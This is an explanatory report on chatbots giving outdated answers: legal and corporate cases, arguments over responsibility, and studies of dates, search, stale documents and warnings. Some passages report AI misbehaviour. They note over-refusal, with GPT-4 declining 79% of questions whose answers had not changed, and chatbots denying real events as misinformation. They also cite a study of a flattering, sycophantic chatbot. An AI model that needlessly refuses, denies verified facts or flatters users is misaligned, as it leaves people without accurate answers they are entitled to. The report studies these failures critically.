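The tool relied on an old wiki page, but its advice may not exactly fit the definition of an outdated answer. The advice was outdated if the page had once been right and the tool repeated it. But the word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a new conclusion from the page, in which case the advice may never have been right.

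Amazon's account is also disputed. According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

The cost of the outdated wiki page is unknown. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a six-hour outage that stopped millions of customers from paying or seeing prices, and mentions lost orders and revenue. But it discusses the outages together, while Amazon calls them separate and unrelated. The engineer's mistake may have caused the six-hour outage or a much smaller one.

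The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), although it is not known how old the chatbot's information was. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

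PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the chatbot's policy fabricated, but it may have been outdated. The tribunal found that the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page, but didn't determine whether Air Canada had ever accepted applications after travel. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

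In a travel case, it is also unclear whether the chatbot's answer was outdated or fabricated. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a feature supplied by the gambling company Bodog, reports that ChatGPT told a traveler that no visa was necessary for Chile, but Chilean officials disagreed. The answer was outdated if Chile had once admitted people of the traveler's nationality without a visa; otherwise it was fabricated. The feature's other main example is plainly a fabrication. Two hikers in Peru paid $160 toward a trip to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. A local guide warned them before they set off into the mountains.

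Of these four cases, only Amazon's is known to involve outdated information, and four cases are too few to show how common such losses are. Chatbots did give outdated answers in the tests of voting and medical questions, but researchers were asking the questions, so nobody lost a vote or got the wrong treatment as a result.

Losses from outdated answers are easier to notice in some subjects than in others. If a chatbot recommends a software function that has been removed, the program usually stops with an error message, and the user loses a few minutes. A taxpayer who applies last year's threshold may not hear from the tax office for months. A patient who follows outdated treatment advice may never learn that the advice changed, or may blame the illness for a bad outcome. Even people who discover the mistake need to know that the rule changed to report the answer as outdated rather than simply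 wrong. Public cases are therefore likely to overrepresent lawsuits and large technical failures.

### Are users responsible for checking?

Amazon attributed its incident to "user error", while admitting that its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. A similar dispute over blame arose after chatbots denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. *Wired* called the denials expected behavior and, according to CJR, urged readers to remember that AI platforms are "likely to be stuck in the past". An answer about Microsoft's Copilot on Microsoft Learn, a support forum, similarly describes strong denials of real events as "expected failure modes of generative AI" and advises users to verify surprising claims against primary sources.

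The Tow Center objects in CJR that *Wired*'s advice shifts responsibility to users. *Wired* may not have meant to go that far, since a failure can be both predictable and the company's fault. An argument that users are responsible would need four premises:

1. Chatbots predictably give outdated answers, because their models have knowledge cutoffs.
2. Users can know this.
3. Users who know it can tell which answers need checking, and can check them.
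4. Someone who could have avoided a loss by checking is responsible for it.

ChatGPT can search the web, so it could have avoided the denial about Maduro despite its training cutoff. Even users who know about cutoffs cannot predict whether the chatbot will search before answering a particular question.

The evidence on checking is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that users can tell which answers need it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, all 27 people who received wrong figures relied on them. The best defense of *Wired*'s advice is that these people had no reason to doubt the particular answer, while a user who remembers the cutoff does. Some evidence supports this defense. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues opened ordinary web pages more often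 when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so a warning about recent events might lead people to check the answers that need it.

None of these experiments tested such a warning, and it would miss outdated answers to questions that don't look like news, such as the one about the workplace limit for lead. Advice to check everything would cover these questions, but following it would take up much of the time that chatbots save. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking.

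It can be reasonable to leave an answer unchecked. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% without a chatbot. At those rates, people with a chatbot would solve more puzzles than people without one if it was right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot that is often wrong can therefore still help users on average. However, this calculation counts every mistake equally, so it does not justify skipping a check when one mistake could make someone miss a vote or a flight.

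In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the idea that a customer is at fault for not checking a chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of the website is accurate and another is not. It also dismissed the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

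This reasoning does not carry over directly to general-purpose chatbots. Air Canada set the policy that its chatbot misdescribed, so the airline was in the best position to describe it correctly. OpenAI does not set Arizona's election rules, and a voter can reasonably see the state's website as the more authoritative source. The decision better supports holding a tax office or an airline responsible for its own chatbot than holding OpenAI responsible for every outdated rule that ChatGPT repeats.

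### Is a missed search a product defect?

The Tow Center bases its case against the companies on their advertising. CJR quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity as promising content "sourced from the Web in real time". The Tow Center argues that a question about the capture of a president is a straightforward current-events question that a search would have answered, and that the chatbots gave outdated answers because they did not use the advertised feature properly. It concludes that this failure is a product defect because users can neither see nor control it.

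The advertising premise is stronger for Perplexity than for OpenAI. Perplexity promised current content without qualification, so it plainly fell short when it denied the capture. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would choose when to search, which allows for wrong choices, although a buyer would reasonably expect it to search when asked about that day's news. The premise that a search would have helped is well supported, because Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly on the same day.

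The strongest reply is that a single failure does not make a product defective. Any chatbot with optional search will sometimes skip a search it needed, so if every such mistake were a defect, all of these chatbots would be defective, however rare their mistakes. The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied a similar principle when it asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, rather than whether its chatbot was always right. By that standard, the Tow Center would need to show how often chatbots skip necessary searches and whether the companies could reasonably have prevented more of these failures, which one question asked on two dates cannot establish.

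Limited computing power may explain why Perplexity did not search, but not why it denied the reports and attributed them to misinformation. A chatbot that has not searched can still say that its information ends at a certain date, which takes almost no extra computing power. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 already rule out such denials.

The companies therefore bear more of the responsibility for the denials about Maduro than the users do. They knew the model's cutoff and could find out whether it had searched, while the users knew neither. But the Tow Center's argument covers only obvious questions about current events, not cases where a chatbot searches and finds an old page, or where nothing in the question suggests that the answer has changed. Amazon was responsible in its case, however it divides the blame internally, because it maintained the wiki, employed the engineer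 and chose to let its engineers use the AI tool.

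## Answers that take account of time

Suppose a factory manager asks a chatbot in 2026 whether a worker's blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter calls for action. To give a time-aware answer, the chatbot needs today's date and an estimate of how likely the legal limit is to have changed since the model's training. If a change is likely enough, the chatbot has to search for the current rules. It then has to judge whether the page it finds still applies, because a page about the old limit can look as official as a page about the new one.

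Researchers have studied each of these steps. Most of their experiments tested outdated answers directly, but measured how well the systems performed, not how people responded.

### Giving the model today's date

The easiest step is to put the current date in the system prompt, as most chatbots' software already does. The date helps determine *t*, the age of the model's knowledge, in the formula 1 − exp(−*rt*), but it doesn't update that knowledge.

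A model may also take in the date only partly. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by asking models directly for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that treats 1960 as past will continue with "was", while "is" or "will" suggests that it treats the year as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

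When a system prompt gave the year, a small open model trained on such prompts stated it correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its answers matched the target for only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, stated the right year every time. Its verb tenses matched the year in only 53% of cases, which was still the highest rate of any model in the study.

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is for chatbots. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, while a chatbot usually has to accept a date only a year or two after its training. The small model's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, and when the prompt gave 2029, the implied year was also 2029. The study also measured verb tenses, not facts, so it does not show that these models name more former officeholders. Still, a chatbot that gives the right year when asked may not use that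 year throughout its answer.

When the prompt gives no date, a model's verb tenses are a good clue to when its training data end. Across 13 models without chat training, the year implied by the tenses was off by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method. The older method is still useful for dating a model's knowledge of particular pages.

### Training on dated text

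Training text usually reaches a model without its date, so the model learns old and new statements side by side. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* tested a simple fix on news articles from 2010 to 2018. The Google researchers put the year in front of each passage, as in "year: 2014", hid a name or date in the passage, and trained a model to fill the gap. Sentences that placed the basketball player LeBron James with the Cavaliers and with the Lakers could then carry different years, so the model could learn to link each team to its years instead of blending the two.

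Training the model with years improved its accuracy slightly. On fill-in questions about facts that change, such as a footballer's club, it scored 29.6 for 2010–2018 and 22.2 for 2019–2020, compared with 28.1 and 19.8 after the same training without years. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct answer. Training with years helped more with updates, because the model could learn from newer articles in a thirtieth of the training steps that retraining from scratch required, with similar results and without catastrophic forgetting of what it had learned before.

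In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to correct a model's outdated answers after its main training. They compiled 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Further training on questions with their 2022 answers raised its score for that year by up to 62% on new questions that contained no date.

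The researchers picked training questions that Llama 2 could already answer correctly at least sometimes. The extra training therefore mostly taught the model which of its stored answers to prefer, and could not supply facts the model had never learned. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and a few worked examples to each question was simpler but helped less.

*TiMoE* (2025) takes another approach to dated training by combining several smaller models, each trained on text from a different period. It switches off the models trained on text from after the date in question. It scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of similar size, which received the date in the prompt. Switching models off keeps later facts out of answers about the past. For a question about today, however, all the models stay on, so any protection against outdated answers has to come from how the system weights them.

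### Estimating how long a fact lasts

Besides today's date, a chatbot needs an estimate of how quickly a fact changes. Zhang and Choi therefore trained a small language model to predict how long a statement stays true. The correct prediction for "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" is four years. The training examples came from 70 kinds of facts in Wikidata, whose entries often include start and end dates. The model's predictions were within three years of the correct duration for 65% of changeable facts from real search questions, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

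They used the predictions to lower the confidence of the two question-answering systems whose calibration had worsened between 2018 and 2021. The method multiplies a system's confidence in an answer by the predicted probability that the fact has not changed in the intervening time. If a system is 90% confident and the fact has a 40% chance of staying true for three years, the new confidence is 36%. For comparison, the researchers also lowered confidence by the same amount for every answer, keeping the total reduction the same.

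| Results against 2021 answers | No change | Same reduction for all | Reduction by predicted duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, from memory | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Calibration error, with old Wikipedia | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy above threshold, from memory | 27.2% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| Accuracy above threshold, with old Wikipedia | 22.4% | 25.6% | 43.5% |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from reducing confidence equally across all answers. This achieved about 63% of the gain for the system that answered from memory and 88% for the one with old Wikipedia. Predicting how long each fact would stay true helped most in choosing which answers to withhold, though only for the Wikipedia system. In the last two rows, the threshold is the confidence level above which 55% of answers were right in 2018. Neither system got back to that accuracy.

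The method also ignores how long a fact has already been true. Under a constant rate of change this makes no difference, but a president three years into a four-year term is much more likely to leave within eighteen months than one who has just taken office. A Weibull distribution can describe such cases. It gives the probability that a fact is still true after time *t* as

exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*),

where *τ* sets the typical lifetime. If *κ* = 1, this is the constant-rate formula with *r* = 1/*τ*. If *κ* is above 1, a change becomes more likely as the fact ages, and if it is below 1, less likely.

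*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fitted such curves to synthetic medical data and found that context matters as much as the kind of fact. The estimated lifetime of a frequently changing measurement was 2.4 days in intensive care and 25.7 days for outpatients. However, for two of the four kinds of facts, two methods of estimating *κ* gave values on opposite sides of 1, so the shape of the curve is harder to learn than the typical lifetime. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) argues that the same kind of information about a user may last for one person and soon expire for another, and that a chatbot should stop answering from a memory that has expired.

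A chatbot that withholds every doubtful answer is of little use. In Zhang and Choi's 2023 tests, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed since 2018, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. A search uses more resources than a refusal, but it can give the user an answer.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the answer has changed, *L* the loss if the user gets an outdated answer, and *c* the cost of a search in computing and waiting time. If a search always finds the right answer, the chatbot should search when

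*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a search costs the equivalent of 2 cents. For someone idly curious about a finance minister's name, an outdated answer might do the equivalent of 5 cents of harm, so a search is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the answer is outdated, is above 40%. If ministers serve four years on average, *p* reaches 40% about two years after the model's cutoff. For a voter who would lose the equivalent of $50 by missing a deadline, a search is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.04%. Even if the deadline changes only once in four years on average, *p* passes that level within 14 hours of the cutoff, so the chatbot should in effect always search.

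An accurate estimate of how long a fact stays true therefore matters mainly when the stakes are modest, because when they are high, almost any plausible estimate leads to a search. The harder problem is that the chatbot seldom has enough information to estimate the stakes. For example, a voter or someone writing a quiz could ask, "When is the Arizona primary?"

Zhang and Choi tested a rule of this kind with a fixed threshold of 50%, which is right when an outdated answer is twice as bad as having to search. Their system consulted an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia when a change was at least 50% likely, and otherwise answered from memory. It consulted Wikipedia for 46% of the 322 questions and got about 66 right, compared with 63 for always consulting it and 56 for never doing so. The three-question lead over always consulting Wikipedia could easily be chance, so the result shows only that the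 rule avoided more than half of the searches without an obvious loss of accuracy.

Today's chatbots decide when to search, and they seem more likely to do so when the answer to a question can change. In 2025, Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-4o through its website and recorded when it searched. Its searches had a correlation of 0.66 with human labels of whether the answer can change, and 0.77 with a measure from the researchers' own classifier. Uncertainty measures taken from other models had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.36. Even a correlation of 0.77 leaves room for many exceptions, and the experiment did not test whether searching improved the answers.

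The classifier sometimes misjudged whether a question's answer changes over time. It treated "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as a question with a permanent answer, so a router that relied on it would have answered from memory instead of searching. It also treated the area of Liechtenstein as changeable, which would have led only to a needless search. Needless searches, the less harmful error, would have been about twice as common as missed ones.

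### What a search adds

In *FRESHLLMS*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much search results improved the answers of models from 2023. They used 500 test questions in four equal groups, one made up of questions with false premises. With each question, they gave the model dated Google results, sorted from oldest to newest, and five worked examples of how to reason from such results. They counted an answer as correct only if every statement in it was accurate and up to date.

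| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within a year or less | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |

The number of search results mattered more than their order. GPT-4 answered 61% of all questions correctly with one result and 78% with fifteen. In a separate comparison that used only short text extracts, accuracy was 74.8% with results sorted by date, 74.0% in the search engine's own order and 72.4% in random order.

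In one variation, Vu and colleagues told the models to check whether a question's premise was valid. GPT-4 caught somewhat more false premises. GPT-3.5 also caught more, but its accuracy on questions with valid premises fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. This shows that a weaker model told to look for false premises can start to reject true ones, even when it is given search results. The finding may be relevant to chatbots that deny real events, but nobody outside the companies knows whether a similar instruction contributed to the denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture.

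### Old and current pages side by side

A search often returns old and current pages together. To study this, *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) generated 96,124 questions about facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia from 2024, and tested three open models on 10,000 of them. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

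One outdated passage reduced accuracy much more than an irrelevant one. With one current and one irrelevant passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 4%. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, those figures were 83% and 10%. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 90% correct to 68%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 80% to 56%. Irrelevant passages alone did little harm, and the largest model still answered 93% correctly with six of them.

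The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 75% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% with the newest first. Vu and colleagues put the newest results last, which would have helped Qwen and hurt Llama.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep old pages out by making their search engine favor recent ones. The share of searches with an outdated page among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a page containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. The outdated pages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they were nearly identical to the current ones apart from the changed facts. Old pages on the open web vary more, which could make them easier or harder to recognize.

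### One old document against a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, removed the current page and tested whether an old document alone could make a model change an answer it already had right. They collected 317 facts that had been reversed, according to official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts for four decades to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

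For each reversal, the researchers prepared a question and a one-line document that gave the old recommendation and its year. They asked a model the question without the document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Then they asked again with the document and counted how many answers were no longer correct. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the final human labels in 185 of 200 cases.

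When the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document, the document overturned 16 of 53 correct medical answers by Llama 3.1 8B (30%) and 19 of 51 by Qwen 2.5 7B (37%). When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned before, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. A company might well give such an instruction to keep its chatbot to the company's own documents, and one forgotten page could then do a lot of harm.

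Larger models were not reliably safer. Under the same instruction, an old document overturned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers in medicine but only 17% in software. These were the highest and lowest rates among the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested in every field.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without a document, yet old documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). They also overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two tests were very small. Ahmed and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.5 was told to follow the document. If it was, its 89% in medicine is comparable to the other models' 66% to 91% with that instruction, and its rate without the instruction could be far lower.

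Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier experiment in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*. Models filled in missing words in the summaries of famous scientific papers, using a search tool that returned only pages from before a chosen date. The date limit affected stronger models less, which suggested that they depend less on the age of what they find. But those models may have learned the summaries in training, and an old page about a scientific topic need not contradict a later discovery, whereas the document in the test by Ahmed and colleagues directly contradicted the correct answer.

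Models are often right to defer to a document. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current medical document instead, each model answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, including nearly all those it had got wrong on its own. A model that ignored documents would lose this benefit, especially on facts that had changed since its training. The model therefore has to determine whether the document or its training is out of date.

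### Dates and expiry dates

A second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help with that decision. They took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model answered the same question with the same document twice, with only the current date in the prompt changed. The old recommendation was still valid on the first date but not on the second. A perfect model would choose the old answer every time on the first date and never on the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. In two further versions, the prompt also specified when the recommendation stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table.

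| Gap in percentage points | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use an explicit end date but do not reliably infer from ordinary dates whether a document still applies. The first conclusion is well supported. The second partly reflects a limit that any reader would face, because a document's date alone does not show whether it is still valid. A medical guideline from 2019 may be valid in 2026 or may have been replaced in 2020. A reader needs to know about the replacement, and a model has that information only if it was in the training data or another document. When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

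Experiments on the models' activations support this simpler view. For up to 20 questions per model, the researchers took the activations at the point where one version of the prompt gives today's date and copied them into the other version. This moved the model's preference most of the way to the other answer. Copying the activations at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the parts of the model involved were also used to compare ordinary dates and numbers, so they are not specific to outdated documents.

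A model may recognize that a document is outdated and still use it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the documents, it still gave the old answer to 32 of the 53 questions in the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that models sometimes identified a passage as outdated and still gave a wrong answer. Having the chatbot's software remove expired documents may therefore work better than relying on the model to ignore them.

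### Why the newest page can be wrong

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a filter that reorders search results before the model sees them. The filter gave equal weight to a document's similarity to the question and how recent it was, and added a small bonus if the text indicated that it replaced something older. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the filter lowered failure rates by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rates were still 53% to 61%.

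When the documents had no dates, results ranged from 4 points better to about 1 point worse. When the dates were wrong, the filter never put the current document first in any of the four fields, which was worse than ignoring dates.

Even an accurate date can mislead, because it usually records when someone wrote or edited a page. A blog post from last week may repeat a rule that ended two years ago, and an official page from 2019 may still be correct. If the newest page announces a law that takes effect in January, the older page is right until then. An old rule can also return, as may happen in Arizona when the temporary deadline for fixing mismatched signatures expires, which would make the oldest page correct again. Xian and colleagues warn that preferring new content can leave out older sources that are still relevant.

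These problems also change the rule for when to search, which assumed that a search always finds the right answer. Let *h* be the probability that a search corrects an outdated answer and *g* the probability that it spoils a correct one. A search is then worthwhile when

[*ph* − (1 − *p*)*g*]*L* > *c*.

Suppose one search in five returns only an old page, and such a page overturns a correct answer 30% of the time, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in medicine. Then *g* is 0.06. If *h* is 0.8, a search does more harm than good whenever *p* is below about 7%, even if it costs nothing. For an office that people hold for four years on average, *p* stays below that level for the first three and a half months after the model's cutoff. Higher stakes do not make such a search worthwhile, because they increase the harm along with the benefit. For the voter with $50 at stake, the chatbot should search better,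 for example by going straight to the state's election website.

### What publishers can do

A chatbot can use an end date only if somebody supplies one. Ahmed and colleagues recommend recording when a rule takes effect, when it ends and what replaces it. A health agency could attach this information to each guideline in machine-readable form, and mark or withdraw an old guideline on the day it publishes the replacement. Wikidata already has start and end dates for many officeholders, but most web pages have at most a publication date.

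Software can partly make up for missing dates. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that combines several search models, each specialized in a different period, to estimate when a document was written. These estimates could help a filter that needs dates. But correctly dating a page to 2019 doesn't show whether its advice became outdated in 2020.

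Publishers also control only their own pages, so an agency that withdraws an old guideline cannot remove the copies on other sites. Blocking automated visitors may make this worse. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, their software could save only 39, because the other pages blocked it or were unavailable. If chatbots face the same obstacles, they may find an old copy more easily than the current original.

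### Showing the reader a date

A chatbot can also avoid presenting an old fact as current by stating the date its answer applies to, as in "As of March 2016, the prime minister is David Cameron." Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to begin its answers with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by a year. They chose the year for each training question by working backwards from 2022 until they reached one whose correct answer appeared among the model's own sampled answers. The year can therefore differ from question to question, which suits a model whose knowledge of different subjects ends at different times.

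A date given by the model may be wrong, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years too early. The date of a retrieved page is easier for the reader to check, although it may be only the date of the last edit. The chatbot could show both the page date and the search date, so that a five-year-old page found today does not look current.

Chatbots could follow newspapers such as the *Guardian*, which puts a notice on old articles on its website giving their age in years. This is most useful to readers who know how fast the subject changes. A five-year-old guide to voting by mail is much more likely to be out of date than a five-year-old account of a past election. Zhang and Choi suggest that a system could also show how long a fact is likely to stay true. A chatbot might add to its answer about lead, "This limit is from 2024, and such limits can change within a few years."

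None of the studies of time-aware systems described here tested whether readers notice the date on an answer or act on it. The closest evidence is the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which marking doubtful numbers in color led more people to ask a useful follow-up question. Those marks showed readers which numbers to doubt, while readers given a date must decide for themselves whether the answer is too old. A date might therefore prompt fewer checks, but it could also appear on answers that the model gives with high confidence, which would not be marked.

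## Saying how uncertain an answer is

A date on an answer leaves readers to decide for themselves whether it is too old. A chatbot could also tell them outright that the answer may be out of date. The case for such warnings has three premises:

1. The system can identify many of the answers that may be outdated.
2. It says so in words that users understand.
3. Users who understand the warning check the answer or hold off acting on it.

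Each premise may hold only some of the time, and these rates multiply. As a made-up example, suppose a system detects 60% of its outdated answers and puts a clear warning on 80% of those, and users heed half of the warnings. Users then catch 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%, of the outdated answers, and the other 76% do as much harm as before. Raising detection to 90% would increase the share caught to 36%, as would getting users to heed three quarters of the warnings.

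False alarms also cause harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are outdated, and that the system identifies 60% of them but also mistakes 10% of the other 950 for outdated ones. If it puts warnings on 80% of the answers it judges outdated, 24 outdated answers and 76 current ones carry a warning. If users heed half the warnings in each group, they catch 12 outdated answers and needlessly check or reject 38 current ones. A needless check takes only a few minutes, but rejecting a correct answer can do as much harm as accepting an outdated one. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are outdated, about 6% of the warnings are right, and users have good reason to stop reading them.

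A warning can take four forms, each of which requires different information.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Chatbots can make mistakes." | Nothing |
| Disclosed cutoff date | "This model's training data end in January 2025." | The model's cutoff |
| Hedge on the particular answer | "I'm not sure, but I think the rate is 20%." | An estimate of how doubtful the answer is |
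| Reason for doubt | "This rate is usually revised each April." | How often and when such facts change |

Researchers have tested disclaimers and hedges on users, but with answers that were wrong for any reason, not outdated ones in particular.

### General disclaimers and cutoff dates

A general disclaimer appears on every answer, whether outdated or current, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones to check.

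*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was randomly either good or bad. One group saw plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the model's less probable words highlighted, and a fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the conclusion themselves.

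The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved their answer more than halfway toward the advice.

| Form of advice | Logic: good advice followed | Logic: bad advice rejected | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
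| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed. Leaving out the conclusion and adding highlighting both led people to reject more bad advice, but they seemed to reject more good advice too. None of the three changes significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

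The evidence that the disclaimer works is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. They also deliberately avoided questions of fact, so participants who took the reminder seriously could think the problem through again, which would not help a voter who has been told last year's deadline. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see it every day may learn to ignore it (alarm fatigue).

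Other studies are less encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. More explicit labels about flattery made it seem less objective but barely changed its influence on them. The experiment did not test outdated answers, but it shows that a warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without much changing what they do with its advice.

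Some people even see a disclaimer as a reason to trust an AI. In Todkar's (2026) survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap*, some thought a disclaimer showed that the AI was honest or self-aware. The survey found no significant effect of a disclaimer's position or boldness, but its measure was poor. Asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, participants gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and 3.40 when there was a bold one.

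*Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks, recommends saving warnings for serious concerns and limiting repetition. It adds that only longer trials can show whether the warnings still hold people's attention once the tool is no longer new.

A cutoff date is more informative than a disclaimer because it shows roughly how old the model's knowledge is. But the reader still has to know how fast the fact changes, and the model's knowledge of the subject may end well before that date. The date is irrelevant if the chatbot took its answer from a web page. Many developers publish no cutoff. Anthropic goes further and instructs Claude Haiku 4.5 to add a caveat on current affairs, but an answer about the workplace limit for lead may not get one.

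### Hedges on particular answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

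When the AI search engine never hedged, people agreed with it 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. With first-person hedges, they agreed 74.8% of the time and were right 72.8% of the time. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 77.6% and 67.9%. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. People without AI, most of whom searched the web, were right most often, at 74.2%, but they would probably not have outperformed people using an AI search engine that was usually right.

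Kim and colleagues also separated the questions the search engine got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the share of each group that participants answered correctly.

| | Engine right, no hedge | Engine right, hedge | Engine wrong, no hedge | Engine wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

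These figures complicate the conclusion that first-person hedges work better. Users' responses to hedged and unhedged answers differed more in the impersonal group than in the first-person group. The first-person group did better overall partly because it was also more skeptical of wrong answers without a hedge. It got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. First-person hedges seem to have reduced trust in the whole system. That could help users when the system fails to detect that an answer is outdated, but it also made them less willing to use the system.

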